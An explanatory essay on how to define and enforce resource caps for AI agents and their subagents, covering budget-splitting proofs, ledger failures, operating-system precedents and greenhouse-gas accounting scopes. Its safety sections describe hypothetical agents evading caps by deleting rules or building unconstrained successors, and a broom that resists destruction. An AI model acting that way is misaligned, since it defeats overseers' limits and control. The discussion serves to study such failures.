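# Measuring the resources an AI agent causes to be consumed

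## Why a limit on resources needs a rule about what counts

An AI agent is a software system that takes on a task, works out the steps and carries them out with little human oversight. Under the definition in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), its actions may include creating files, acting on the web and "delegating tasks to other agents". *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent's behaviour as a path of steps, each of which is a call to a language model, the use of a tool such as a database or an email account, or a handover to another agent. A language model chooses the steps while the agent is running, and a path can have anywhere from a handful of steps to thousands, so it is hard to tell at the start how much a task will consume. Agents can also hire people for physical work. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual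 labor tasks* reports that RentAHuman, a site for such hiring, carries more than 11,000 job ads. One offered $30 an hour for counting pigeons in Washington, and an agent helping to run a convention paid somebody to deliver beer when supplies ran low.

A resource cap is a stated maximum amount of some resource (energy, computation, money, material, human time) that an agent's activity may take. Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, write it as an inequality. Each resource $i$ has a budget $b_i$ and a running total $c_i(t)$, and the agent must keep

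$$c_i(t) \le b_i \quad \text{for every } i.$$

The run ends when any single budget is used up, however much remains of the others. Nearly all the difficulty in applying the inequality is in defining $c_i(t)$, because somebody has to decide which events add to it.

Engineers want such caps for an ordinary reason, which is money. Ye and Tan tell of a team that deployed four cooperating agents in late 2025. Two of them fell into a loop of asking each other for clarification, nobody noticed for eleven days, and the bill came to $47,000. Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, collected 63 confirmed cases of agents overrunning their budgets between 2023 and 2026, across 21 software frameworks. (Khan went looking for failures, so the catalogue shows that they recur and gives no idea how often.)

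Engineers today mostly cap resources that a computer can meter. Ye and Tan list tokens (the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes), calls to outside software, rounds of work, web searches, seconds of computing time, and dollars as common ones. The list leaves out electricity, material and human hours, so a courier's afternoon of work would be counted only by its price. Even dollars can't always be metered by the program that runs the agent. In *Concordat* (2026), a software system for running agents, that program counts tokens and tool calls itself, but the surrounding application has to enter the dollars because the program has no access to model prices.

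### The safety case for caps

Safety researchers had a different worry, about agents much more capable than these. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a system built to pursue almost any goal will tend to seek more resources, because they would help it achieve that goal. His example was a chess robot whose only aim is to beat highly rated opponents. More hardware would let it play more and better chess, so the robot will try to get more, although acquiring it is not part of its goal.

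*We can build safe systems using mathematical proof* (Omohundro 2013) proposes blocking this resource-seeking from outside. Engineers would build a formal model of the machine and its software, then prove within that model that the program obeys certain constraints whatever its goal. Early systems should provably run only on specified hardware, use only specified resources, shut down reliably under specified conditions, and limit their own self-improvement so that the other constraints keep holding. These limits would remove a system's ability to gain more resources. They were also meant to be temporary. *The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward* (Omohundro 2013) compares the limited systems to the wooden form under an unfinished stone arch. People would use them to design less limited successors, each with its own proofs.

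Omohundro acknowledged that a proof about a machine is only as reliable as its model of the machine, and that a system with a motive to break its constraints would look for states in which the model is wrong. Cryptographers had already encountered this problem when one virtual machine extracted a secret key from another, supposedly separate one by observing traces in the processor they shared. For systems that act in the physical world, he thought the best achievable guarantee was a tight bound on the probability of a bad outcome.

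In his slides, Omohundro's list of desired safety properties included the requirement that computation initiated by the program must not violate the other properties. So he had seen that a limit on one program does little if the program can start a second one without the limit. But the requirement covers only computation, so it doesn't apply to a printing firm that takes an order from the agent or to the person delivering beer.

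Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, focused on the goal. If an AI can meet its goal with few resources, a cap has less consumption to prevent. *Task (AI goal)*, an entry on the explanatory website Arbital, defines a task as a goal that an AI can satisfy as fully as possible by optimising a bounded part of space, for a limited time, with a limited amount of effort. Making as many paperclips as possible meets none of these conditions. A more instructive failure is the broomstick in Disney's "sorcerer's apprentice", which Mickey Mouse orders to fill a cauldron.

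Suppose the order is to have the cauldron at least 90% full by 1 pm. The broom's utility (its score for an outcome) is 1 if that happens and 0 if it doesn't. This looks bounded in space, time and effort. But a broom that maximises *expected* utility is maximising the probability that the cauldron is full, and that probability never quite reaches 1, since its cameras or its memory might be faulty. One more bucket always raises it a little. There can then be an endless series of plans $\pi_1, \pi_2, \pi_3, \ldots$, each more laborious than the last, with

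$$E[U \mid \pi_1] < E[U \mid \pi_2] < E[U \mid \pi_3] < \cdots$$

and the broom floods the workshop. In the cartoon it also repairs itself when Mickey tries to destroy it, and it builds helpers that go on pouring.

The entry fixes this by changing the decision rule so that the broom accepts any plan with expected utility of at least 0.95, carries it out and stops. The broom then has no reason to keep going, but the rule doesn't forbid it to flood the workshop. Preventing that would take a further measure, such as an impact penalty, which is subtracted from an agent's reward in proportion to how much the agent changes the world. "Limited effort" also leaves a gap. Arbital's *Mild optimization* points out that a broom willing to accept "good enough" may find it easy to build a second machine that isn't. The first machine's effort stays small while the second optimises as hard as it can. The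 entry says this should not count as a mild solution, but a limit on effort rules it out only if it includes the second machine's effort.

In EA Global's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), Eric Drexler described AI systems as performing services for people "in bounded time with bounded resources". That is a fair description of most of what agents do now, but it doesn't specify whether the bounds cover work they delegate.

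### The objections on LessWrong

Several participants in *Why not just write failsafe rules into the superintelligent machine?*, a thread on the forum LessWrong that was running by March 2011, thought a flat numerical rule would not be enough if changing an agent's goal is hard. They considered an agent that maximises paperclips and has a built-in rule to create only 10,000 a day. It could delete the rule. It could also keep the rule and set up other paperclip makers that lack it, or make giant paperclips that later break into millions of small ones. In the last two cases, the agent still makes only 10,000 paperclips a day, but the rule doesn't limit the total supply.

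The problem arises because the goal covers all the paperclips that exist, while the rule covers only the ones this agent makes. A contributor to *Why not just write failsafe rules into the superintelligent machine?* suggested changing the goal instead, so that the agent gets credit only for paperclips it makes itself, up to a daily maximum. The contributor doubted that such an agent would have any reason to get around the rule, though it might still do terrible things to protect its future output. Another contributor compared the paperclip agent to a businessman who owes half his earnings in tax and moves them into a shelter abroad. He complies with the tax law because the money no longer counts as "his earnings" under that law. A third pointed out that a failsafe in the first system might not be present in the systems it goes on to build.

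One participant disagreed, arguing that if limits on time, space and energy are part of what the agent is optimising, it will respect them however intelligent it becomes. An agent told to compute as many digits of pi as it can with a given amount of energy, he held, will do that and halt. Someone objected that an agent that gains by going as close as possible to its limit also gains by knowing exactly how close it is, and finding out takes resources. If the cap leaves out the checking, the agent can use unlimited resources on better and better measurement. If a second cap covers the checking, the agent has to use more resources to check how near it is to that cap, and so on, which the objector called an infinite tower of limits. One reply is to count the checking against the original cap, but the objection does establish that the resources used for measurement have to be counted somewhere.

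These arguments are about imagined agents, and most assume a relentless maximiser searching for a way round its rule. Present-day agents may not be like that, but the paperclip loophole doesn't depend on this assumption. An agent that hands work to others moves consumption out of its own count, whether it is trying to cheat or just getting the work done in the ordinary way.

In all these cases, the cap lacks a boundary, meaning a rule that fixes which activities an account includes. Tyler faced the same problem in *Stopping Superintelligence* when asking how to switch off a powerful machine. Doing so requires knowing what the machine consists of, since it may have built other machines and hired subcontractors who still want to finish the job. He suggested counting the machines it builds as part of its body, so that they are switched off with it, and having it keep track of its subcontractors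 and tell them to stop. That boundary is sensible for switching a machine off, but it isn't obviously right for counting energy.

### A booklet order

In an example with invented numbers, an agent has a cap of 20 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of energy and must produce printed booklets that advertise a museum's open day. The agent itself uses 2 kWh. It starts three subagents (AI agents that another agent starts or builds to do part of its work), each of which uses 3 kWh. It then orders 100 units of printing from a firm.

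The 2 kWh are the agent's *direct consumption*, which is what its own running uses. *Delegated consumption* is what subagents, tools, firms or people use while carrying out work the agent gave them. Here that means the subagents' 9 kWh and the electricity for the printing press, since the firm is doing a job for the agent. *Supply-chain consumption* is what it took to make and deliver the things that the agent or its delegates use or buy, such as the paper and ink, the lorry that brought them, and a share of the servers the agent runs on. The paper mill's consumption counts here rather than as delegated because the mill isn't carrying out work the agent gave it. *Induced consumption* is what others use because the agent changed their choices, without working for it. If the booklets persuade two hundred people to drive to the museum, the petrol they use is induced consumption.

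Before the printing, the agent's total is 2 kWh if only direct consumption counts and $2 + 3 \times 3 = 11$ kWh if the subagents count too, both under the cap of 20 kWh. If each of the 100 printed units takes $e$ kWh, the total becomes $2 + 100e$ without the subagents and $11 + 100e$ with them. The agent stays under its cap either way if $e$ is below 0.09, and exceeds it either way if $e$ is above 0.18. Between those values, whether it exceeds the cap depends on whether the subagents count. If the printing doesn't count, the agent could order ten thousand units and still report 11 kWh with the subagents included.

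Nobody can just look up $e$ either, because its value depends on what is counted. The firm's electricity meter gives one value, and a count that goes back to the paper mill gives a larger one.

### Using up and holding

An agent uses up energy, but it only occupies a server, which somebody else can use afterwards. Other people lose the use of the server while the agent has it, so the natural unit is machine-hours. A cap might apply either to total machine-hours or to the number of machines the agent holds at any one moment. A printing press is also only occupied, while paper is used up, apart from whatever gets recycled. Human time is used up too, and none of it can be recovered.

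Money can be counted as consumed or not. When the agent pays the printer, the money leaves the agent's budget, but the payment itself doesn't use anything up, and the printer can spend the money again. Money can also be reserved, which means the agent hasn't spent it but can't use it for anything else. The ledger in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) therefore has separate columns for available, reserved and committed amounts, along with a few others, and the columns must always add up to the amount issued.

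The amount reserved can be much larger than the amount spent. Khan built a tool that reserves money before each call to a model, and its default estimates are four to six times what the calls actually cost. A business running 1,000 sessions a day at an average of 50 cents spends $500 but, at the high end of that range, reserves $3,000. With a cap of $1,000 a day, the business is well within the limit if the cap counts spending, but at three times the limit if it counts reservations.

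### Two questions about the same kilowatt-hour

Even if everyone agrees that the agent's cap applies to energy consumed and that the press used 5 kWh to print the booklets (another invented figure), two questions remain about those 5 kWh.

The electricity could count toward the total of the printing firm that used it, the agent that ordered the job, or the museum that wanted the booklets. An *attributional account* assigns shares of actual consumption to actors under a fixed rule.

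A *consequential account* counts what would not have been consumed without the action. It compares total consumption with a *baseline*, which is often a situation in which the agent does nothing. If the firm was fully booked and would have given the slot to another customer with a similar job, the press would have used its 5 kWh anyway, so the agent's order made no difference to that part of the total. An attributional rule might still assign all 5 kWh to the agent. For the visitors' petrol, the consequential account can be the one that assigns more to the agent. Most of that petrol might not have been burned without the booklets, but a rule that assigns fuel to whoever burns it would assign none of it to the agent.

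A cap of 20 kWh could refer to either kind of total. Companies and governments have been arguing over the same two questions about greenhouse gases for more than two decades.

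## Budgets passed down to subagents

Delegated consumption is easiest to count when an agent and all its subagents run inside one computer system that meters each of them. Whatever a subagent uses then counts toward the agent that started it and every agent above that one, up to the first agent, or root. Engineers usually enforce this by splitting budgets. When an agent starts a subagent, it hands over part of its budget and can no longer use that part.

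### The rule and its proof

Suppose agent $A$ has a budget $B_A$, uses $c_A$ itself, and starts $k$ subagents (its "children") with budgets $B_1, \ldots, B_k$. The rule is

$$c_A + B_1 + \cdots + B_k \le B_A.$$

For an agent without children, this reduces to $c_A \le B_A$. If every agent follows the rule, the whole tree of agents stays within the root's budget. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (Talluri, Anne and colleagues, 2026) proves this by induction from the bottom of the tree upwards. $T_A$ denotes everything that $A$ and the agents below it use.

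An agent at the bottom has no children, so $T_A = c_A \le B_A$. For an agent higher up, assume that each child's part of the tree has stayed within that child's budget, so $T_i \le B_i$. Then

$$T_A = c_A + \sum_i T_i \;\le\; c_A + \sum_i B_i \;\le\; B_A,$$

where the first inequality is the assumption about the children and the second is the rule. Repeating the step up to the root gives $T_{\text{root}} \le B_{\text{root}}$. The number of subagents and the number of layers don't appear in the result, so an agent can't get round its cap by starting more subagents. With several resources, the rule has to hold for each one separately. Talluri and colleagues budget six: rounds of work, tool calls, tokens, seconds, retries and handovers.

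The term $c_A$ is easy to leave out. Without it, an agent's own use and its children's combined budgets would each have to fit within its budget, but their sum would not. An agent with 20 kWh could then use all 20 and also give 20 to a child, which could do the same, so a chain of five agents could use 100 kWh. Talluri and colleagues run into this gap halfway through their proof and close it by adding in the parent's own use. Their worked example doesn't fully reflect the correction, though. An orchestrator (an agent that directs others) has 30 rounds of work and 100 tool calls, and its three subagents receive 15, 10 and 5 rounds and 50, 35 and 15 calls. That allocates its whole budget, so under the full rule the orchestrator couldn't take any steps of its own.

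### The booklet order as a ledger

The agent with the booklet order has a cap of 20 kWh. It uses 2 kWh, then divides the other 18 into three budgets of 6 for its subagents. Each subagent uses 3 kWh and returns the 3 it didn't need.

| Stage | Used | Reserved for subagents | Available to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| After the agent's own work | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| After it hands out three budgets | 2 | 18 | 0 |
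| After the subagents finish | 11 | 0 | 9 |

Every row adds up to 20. When a subagent finishes, its budget shrinks to what it used, so the rule still holds and the agent can safely give the returned 9 kWh to another subagent. A subagent can also divide its own 6 kWh without involving the agent at the top, for example by keeping 1 and giving 2.5 to each of two helpers.

The third row would be awkward in practice, because the agent has no budget left to read what its subagents send back. Reading it can take many tokens. Garg (2026), in *The Orchestrator's Tax*, describes running four subagents in the programming tool Claude Code and following the main agent's suggestion to check on them. The check loaded a subagent's full transcript, tens of thousands of tokens long, into the main agent's working text, and a later check did the same. Those tokens belong in $c_A$, and their number is hard to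 predict. Ye and Tan recommend holding back 10 to 15% of the total for coordination and surprises.

Splitting the budget also means that a subagent that needs 7 kWh has to stop at 6, even if the other two each have 3 kWh to spare. Ye and Tan propose a shared pool, where finished agents return what they didn't use and slower ones can draw on it. The pool doesn't help an agent that runs out before the others have finished.

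### When nobody knows the cost in advance

Ye and Tan tested splitting a budget among three agents on 50 research topics, from technology to health. One agent searched for material, a second analysed it and a third wrote a report. The total budget was 100,000 tokens, and the first agent could make at most six web searches. For comparison, they also ran the same kind of pipeline without limits. In all 50 trials, the agents' budgets added up to no more than the total. But in one trial, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the system stopped it.

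The result of no violations is about allocations, and the overrun is about use. A model provider reports the full token count only after a call has finished, so the monitoring program can refuse the next call but can't stop the current one at the limit. This breaks the bottom step of the proof, where $c_A \le B_A$. Suppose that a single call can use at most $m$ tokens and that each agent makes one call at a time. Each agent can then overshoot by up to $m$, and a tree of $n$ agents can use as much as

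$$B_{\text{root}} + nm.$$

The overshoot may be tolerable with three subagents, but with a thousand it could be far larger than the budget.

Ye and Tan also had pairs of agents attempt 70 programming problems, with one writing code and the other testing it. Average use fell from 34,606 tokens, with no token limit and up to six rounds, to 3,461 with limits of 50,000 tokens and three rounds. The share of problems solved fell from 60% to 52.9%, which could be chance. The token cap probably contributed little to the saving, since average use was far below 50,000. The saving could instead have come from the lower limit on rounds or from the running updates the agents saw on their remaining budget. Such updates can't replace a hard limit, because language models often exceed a tight budget that they have only been told about.

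Khan's tool prevents overspending by reserving money before each call and refusing any call whose reservation exceeds the remaining budget. It recorded no overruns in 382 sessions with real models. Its guarantee holds only if the estimate is at least as high as the actual cost and the provider obeys the output length limit and reports usage truthfully. The output length condition fails for models that reason at length before answering, because providers bill for hidden reasoning tokens that the limit doesn't cover. Khan found that first attempts to allow for these tokens could be wrong by a factor of ten. For those models, Khan recommends using the provider's own reasoning controls as the main cap and the tool as a backup.

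Talluri and colleagues move the check earlier still. Their program goes through the whole plan of agents and budgets once and rejects it if any parent has promised too much, before anybody calls a model. At that point no agent has used anything, so $c_A$ has to be a maximum set aside for the parent instead of a measurement. Their proof has three assumptions:

- Every tool call has a fixed cost.
- Every search through the code ends within a fixed depth, so that no run goes on for ever.
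- At each step an agent chooses from a finite number of actions.

The assumption of fixed costs is the doubtful one, since the same request to a language model can produce a short answer one time and a long one the next. If costs are random, Talluri and colleagues can guarantee only that *average* use stays within the budget, which is compatible with frequent overruns. They add a bound on large ones. If a run has at most $n$ steps and each step uses at most $M$ tokens, then

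$$\Pr(T_A \ge B_A + t) \le \exp\!\left(-\frac{2t^2}{nM^2}\right).$$

They take $n = 50$ and $M = 6{,}000$ and describe the chance of using double the budget as vanishing. The formula gives about 1 in 67,000 for a budget of 100,000 tokens, but 6% for a budget of 50,000. It gives 97% for exceeding the smaller budget by a tenth, so it rules out almost nothing there. The bound is therefore useful for ruling out extreme overruns of large budgets, but much less useful for keeping to a cap.

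The experiments also don't establish how the rule performs when the budget is tight. The system completed all five test pipelines, but they used about 6,000 tokens each on average, and the orchestrator's budget in the standard setting is 500,000.

### Copies and negative budgets

The proof also assumes that handing over a budget removes it from the parent. Several systems have got this wrong. An early version of *Concordat* accepted negative amounts, so a parent with 20 units could give a child −5 and have 25 left. The next version fixed this. A child also must not have an unlimited budget for a resource that is limited for its parent, and *Concordat* forbids this.

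Microsoft found a different mistake while building TokenOps, a system for limiting the cost of agent runs. A research agent and a summarising agent worked on the same task in separate processes, under a cap of $2. Each process counted only its own agent's spending, so together the agents could spend $4. The software passed every test because each count was correct by itself.

A shared counter can allow overspending when subagents run at the same time, because several of them can check the remaining budget before any has recorded its spending, and each finds enough money for one more call. Khan reproduced this in ordinary Python code, which overspent in all 30 runs. Adding a lock, so that only one subagent at a time can check and update the counter, reduced that to zero. So did Khan's own tool, which, unlike a lock, programmers can't forget to use. In this tool, a budget is an object that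 the programmer can move but not copy, and a program that tries to use one after giving it away won't compile.

Microsoft's fix was a single ledger that both agents read and write. Checking it strictly requires a network request before every call, so by default each process reads a local copy and corrects the shared total just afterwards. This is faster, but two agents can briefly work from an outdated total.

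### Lost replies and late payments

Lost messages can cause agents to overspend a budget even when the coordinator's arithmetic is correct. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* gives an example in which a coordinator may make two payments and assigns one each to workers A and B. B makes its payment. A sends a payment request, but the reply gets lost. After a while the coordinator assumes that A has failed and reassigns A's apparently unused payment to B, which makes a second payment. Then A's original payment goes through. The workers have now made three payments on a budget for two, although each allocation looked right when the coordinator made it.

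The same thing could happen to the booklet agent. If one of its subagents stops responding and the agent gives that subagent's 6 kWh to a replacement, both might be running. Total consumption could then reach $2 + 4 \times 6 = 26$ kWh, despite the cap of 20 kWh.

Waiting longer before taking the budget back doesn't solve the problem. At any moment, a coordinator that has heard nothing can't tell whether the payment never happened or the confirmation is late. The paper's solution is to treat the budget as a stock of credits, each with exactly one owner, and to hold a credit in escrow while its fate is unclear:

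1. Before a worker sends a request, the ledger reserves enough credits for its maximum possible charge.
2. The ledger then marks those credits as possibly spent and issues a permit. The gateway, a program through which all payments must pass, accepts no request without one.
3. If a receipt arrives, the ledger books the actual charge and releases the rest.
4. If the gateway proves that the payment didn't happen and never can, the ledger releases all the credits.
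5. If neither arrives, the credits stay frozen, and an administrator may eventually write them off.

In the example, A's credit would stay frozen, B would have nothing more to spend, and the late payment would be the second instead of the third, so the cap would hold. The disadvantage is that if A's payment had failed and nobody could prove it, the agent could never use one of the two payments its budget allows, so it might get less done.

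Escrow also handles subagents with more than one parent. If two branches each pass a shared reviewer a reference to the same 6 kWh, the reviewer must receive 6 kWh, not 12, so the ledger traces each credit to its origin before merging budgets.

The paper proves that some loss of flexibility is unavoidable. Suppose two branches lose contact with each other while one unassigned credit remains, and each must be able to approve a request using only its own information. If a request reaches just one branch, that branch has to approve it. If requests reach both, each branch has the same information as it would if it alone had received a request, so both approve and two actions use one credit. Preventing this requires either assigning the credit to one branch beforehand or sometimes making a branch wait. A shared ledger like Microsoft's makes branches wait when they can't reach it. Splitting the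 budget in advance lets them continue, but can leave credits unused in one branch when another needs them.

The guarantee that actual charges stay within the budget depends on nine assumptions:

| What the proof assumes | What could happen otherwise |
|---|---|
| Nobody can forge a budget or a credit | An agent issues itself more |
| The ledger saves each change completely or not at all | A crash duplicates or loses credits |
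| The system issues each budget once, and every transfer ends as either accepted or cancelled | Sender and receiver both own the credit |
| The system identifies the action and its resource correctly before sending a request | A payment goes down as a free enquiry |
| The gateway carries out a repeated request only once and refuses new requests on a withdrawn budget | A retry pays twice |
| The gateway can enforce a maximum charge | The bill exceeds the reservation |
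| Receipts are complete and never contradict one another | A false report of failure releases spent credits |
| Connecting software preserves amounts and identifiers | Ledger and gateway treat one request as two |
| The agent has no other route to the action | It pays with a card that isn't in the ledger |

The evidence for the design so far comes from small tests. An exhaustive search of a model with two credits and two workers found no violation in 16,592 distinct states. A prototype then completed ten runs without breaking the rule, although the testers killed its processes nine times at awkward moments. When the testers put back the refund after a timeout, their checks caught the resulting overspending. The tests used no language model, which is reasonable for testing a ledger, but they therefore don't show how much budget real agents would freeze.

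### Charging work to whoever asked for it

Designers of operating systems have faced a version of this problem. Much of a web server's work happens in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles network traffic. Most systems in the 1990s charged that work to whichever program was running when a message arrived, or to no program at all. In *Resource Containers*, Banga, Druschel and Mogul (1999) proposed a separate account for each activity, such as serving one visitor to a website. The kernel charges everything it does for that visitor to the visitor's account. If the server uses a helper program to generate a page, it passes the account to the helper, whose work is charged there too. An account can have child accounts, and their combined use counts against the parent's limits.

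On an unmodified system, four simultaneous requests that needed helper programs left the main server with only 40% of the processor, and it delivered ordinary pages at 44% of its maximum rate. The accounting added little overhead, since creating a container took about 2.4 microseconds and serving a small page took 338. Attributing delegated work to the client was therefore practical even for jobs lasting a fraction of a millisecond, as long as everything happened on one machine.

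KeyKOS, an older operating system, gave each program a meter that counted down as the program used processor time. The program stopped when the meter reached zero, but could resume without losing data if somebody topped up the meter. The meters formed a hierarchy with a single meter at the top, and processor time used by a program counted against its own meter and every meter above it. A parent didn't have to divide its allowance in advance, because all its descendants would stop when its own meter ran out. However, in *Questions regarding KeyKOS, EROS, CapROS*, a developer of the later system EROS recalls that the scheme became fragile on machines with several processors, and that clever abusers could interfere with scheduling because the hierarchy had no bound. Ethereum, a blockchain that runs programs, charges for computation in a unit called gas, and whoever sends a transaction pays for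 all the nested calls it sets off.

### What current products count

Products for building agents mostly count rounds, time and tokens. Ye and Tan compared eight of them, including OpenAI's Agents SDK, Google's ADK and Amazon Bedrock. All eight let a developer limit the number of rounds and the running time, and all at least partly support token limits. None of them makes sure that subagents' budgets fit within their parent's budget.

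Developers therefore have to pass budgets down to subagents themselves. AWS's *AGENTSUS01-BP01 Design specialized agents with explicit resource boundaries*, a page of design advice from Amazon's cloud business, recommends giving each agent a time limit, a memory limit and a token budget. It also recommends passing the remaining time, tokens and retries to every child, and warns that otherwise total resource use is unbounded, regardless of the top agent's limits. In one of Amazon's tools, developers do this by setting a time limit and a number of retries on every nested step.

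Spending limits often apply to users, teams, projects or access keys rather than to tasks. A comparison by Microsoft found this in LiteLLM, Portkey and Cloudflare's AI Gateway. These limits can stop further spending, but a budget for one key doesn't cover a task that uses several. A team budget in LiteLLM can cover a whole task if every call uses that team's key. LangGraph and CrewAI, two popular frameworks, limit the number of steps, and a single step can use thousands of tokens. Microsoft's own system, TokenOps, sets a budget for each run, meaning all the calls made for one task. Of these designs, this is the closest to a cap on everything an agent delegates. In a trial of 27 runs, TokenOps reduced the average cost from 6.8 cents to 1.4 cents and raised the number of runs that finished within their cap from 18 to 26. The sample was small, and Microsoft was testing a system it had built.

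To enforce the booklet agent's 20 kWh cap with any of these products, someone would first have to convert tokens or machine time into kilowatt-hours, and the enforcement would be only as accurate as that conversion.

### Where the ledger stops

After its subagents finish, the booklet agent has 9 kWh left and orders the printing. The firm's press isn't part of the metered system, so the energy ledger doesn't change. If the agent also has a budget in dollars, the payment appears there, but only as the price of the printing. Ye and Tan provide for such payments with an "external cost" limit, which is $5 in their example. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* can ensure that the agent doesn't pay twice, but its guarantee covers only actions that pass through the gateway.

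The firm could report its energy use with its invoice, and the agent could subtract that from its 9 kWh. But if the cap covers the supply chain, the firm would also need figures from its paper supplier, which is why some accountants have proposed ledgers that pass emissions from firm to firm. A person hired to count pigeons could report hours worked. Both numbers come from outside the system, and the agent's own meter can't check them. Resource use by subagents outside the agent's command is even harder to measure, since there may be nobody to send a report.

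A price limit restricts how much an agent can buy, but price is a poor guide to energy use. The booklet agent could close its three subagents and have an outside AI service do the same work. If the service also uses 9 kWh, total consumption is unchanged, but the agent's energy ledger falls from 11 kWh to 2 kWh. If the service offers a free trial, the dollar ledger doesn't change.

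## Where carbon accounts draw their boundaries

Companies can lower their count of greenhouse gas emissions by handing work to an outside service, as the booklet agent did with its energy count. The usual rules for counting those emissions have been used far more widely than any boundary for AI agents. They come from the Greenhouse Gas Protocol (GHG Protocol), a partnership of businesses, governments and other organisations that began in 1998 and published its first standard for companies in 2001. According to GHG Protocol's *Corporate Accounting and Reporting Standard (Corporate Standard), Version 3.0 Standard Development Plan* (2026), more than 40 jurisdictions are adopting, or plan to adopt, a disclosure rule that requires companies to follow the Corporate Standard.

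### What belongs to a company

The GHG Protocol sorts a company's emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 covers sources the company owns or controls, such as its boilers and vans. Scope 2 covers the generation of the electricity, steam, heat and cooling it buys. Scope 3 covers everything else in its value chain, including its suppliers, their suppliers, and whatever happens to its products after it sells them. Scope 3 has 15 categories, among them purchased goods and services, business travel, employee commuting, the use of sold products, and investments.

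For an agent's energy use, Scopes 1 and 2 together come close to direct consumption, since servers run on bought electricity. Scope 3 mixes delegated and supply-chain consumption, because the printing firm's press and the paper mill that supplies it would both count as purchased goods and services. Scope 3 also includes some customer activity, part of which is induced consumption.

A company has to decide which operations are its own before it can apply the scopes. The current standard offers three rules for deciding. Under *equity share*, a company counts each operation's emissions in proportion to its ownership share. Under *financial control*, it counts all emissions from operations whose financial and operating policies it can direct for its own economic benefit, and none from other operations. Under *operational control*, it counts all emissions from operations where it has full authority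 to introduce and carry out operating policies.

Suppose that a plant emits 1,000 tonnes a year. Firm A owns 40% of it and runs it from day to day, while Firm B owns 60% and includes the plant in its consolidated accounts. (The figures are invented.)

| Rule | Tonnes A counts as its own | Tonnes B counts as its own |
|---|---|---|
| Equity share | 400 | 600 |
| Financial control | 0 | 1,000 |
| Operational control | 1,000 | 0 |

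The two firms may choose different rules. If A uses operational control and B uses financial control, each counts all 1,000 tonnes. If A uses financial control and B uses operational control, neither counts any as its own, though each would still list a share of the emissions under Scope 3 investments.

GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Revisions* (2025), a progress update on changes still under discussion, proposes to drop the equity share approach. Only 2% of the companies reporting to CDP, a disclosure platform, used it in 2023. Companies would normally count whatever they include in their consolidated financial statements. They could still choose operational control, which would be redefined as the "power or practical ability to direct or implement" an operation's policies, processes or daily activities, particularly those that affect emissions. Legal ownership wouldn't determine control.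 If several parties were involved, the one with the most such power would have control.

Ownership and financial control don't help much with an agent, which normally owns nothing and publishes no accounts. The new test for operational control fits better. An agent can start, instruct and stop its subagents, so they fall inside its boundary. It can order 100 units of printing but can't tell the firm how to run the press, so the press falls outside. The outside AI service is harder to place, because the agent's instructions largely determine how much text the service's model reads and writes, but the provider chooses the hardware and how efficiently to use it. It isn't obvious whether the agent or the provider has more power over the energy use.

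### How outsourcing moves emissions

Suppose a furniture maker's delivery vans emit 100 tonnes (Scope 1), the electricity it buys accounts for 40 (Scope 2), and the rest of its value chain emits 300 (Scope 3). It then sells the vans to a haulier and pays the haulier to drive the same routes. Its Scope 1 emissions fall to zero and its Scope 3 emissions rise to 400, so the total stays at 440 tonnes. If the furniture maker had a target for Scopes 1 and 2 only, it could report a 71% cut even though the vans burned as much diesel as before.

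A cap on an agent's direct consumption has the same weakness. If the cap also covers delegated consumption, the booklet agent gains nothing by replacing its subagents with the outside service.

Under the existing Scope 3 rules, an activity is relevant to a company's account if the company used to do it in-house, or if other companies in its sector usually do. GHG Protocol's *Scope 3 Standard Revisions* (2026) would keep this criterion with small changes of wording. Applied to agents, it would include the outside AI service, since other agents commonly do such work with their own subagents, but probably not the printing. However, relevance only supports a recommendation to include an activity. The current corporate standard doesn't require companies to report Scope 3, although the drafts would change that.

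### The 2026 draft

The March 2026 update on Scope 3 records work in progress by a group of 65 people from companies, governments, universities and other organisations. GHG Protocol plans to consult the public on a full draft in the second quarter of 2027 and to publish the final standard in late 2028, so any of the proposals might still change.

Companies must currently account for all their Scope 3 emissions but may leave some out if they disclose and justify the omission. Some have left out whole categories as insignificant or beyond their influence, even when those emissions were part of their business model. Under the working group's main proposal, companies would have to report at least 95% of their required emissions, a threshold that matches existing practice at CDP and at the Science Based Targets initiative, which approves companies' climate targets.

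| Revision | Proposed rule | Alternatives the group considered | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | Report at least 95% of required emissions | 100%, 97–99%, 90%, 85%, 80%, or the old wording | 87% |
| B2 | Estimate all required emissions each year, by any method, to justify exclusions | Requiring the best available data; checking every three or five years | 87% |
| B3 | Accept a rough "hotspot analysis" as that estimate | Restricting the methods; publishing the result separately | 98% |
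| B4 | Disclose and justify exclusions of required emissions only | The same options as for B1 to B3 | 96% |
| B5 | Leave out negligible items on judgement, within the 5% | No such clause; a separate allowance; a fixed ceiling such as 0.5% | 86% |
| B6 | Use different marks for "not applicable" and "excluded" | None | 100% |
| B7 | Report required and optional emissions separately | No separate reporting | 100% |
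| B8 | Update the standard's worked example to fit the 5% limit | None | 92% |
| B9 | Exempt later uses of intermediate products if nobody can reasonably estimate them | The old wording; no exemption | 89% |
| B10 | Recommend including relevant optional emissions, and list signs of influence | Making relevance a requirement; defining levels of influence | 86–98% |
| B11 | Add a category 16 for other value-chain activities, mostly optional | Requiring them above a threshold; counting only a share | 100% for having rules, but no unanimity on their content |

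Separating required from optional emissions matters for the 95% rule because optional emissions can be large and very uncertain. If the total included them, a new estimate of one of them could change whether a company had reached 95%.

Revision B10 also recommends that a company include relevant emissions from small sources it can influence, even if they fit within the 5% it may leave out. The draft lists actions that may indicate influence, including working with or switching suppliers, buying low-emission materials, redesigning products, replacing equipment, and encouraging low-emission behaviour. The group considered defining *levels* of influence, but worried that these might have no scientific basis. Companies would therefore use their own judgement about influence, and would be free to ignore the recommendation.

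### How to know 95% of an unmeasured total

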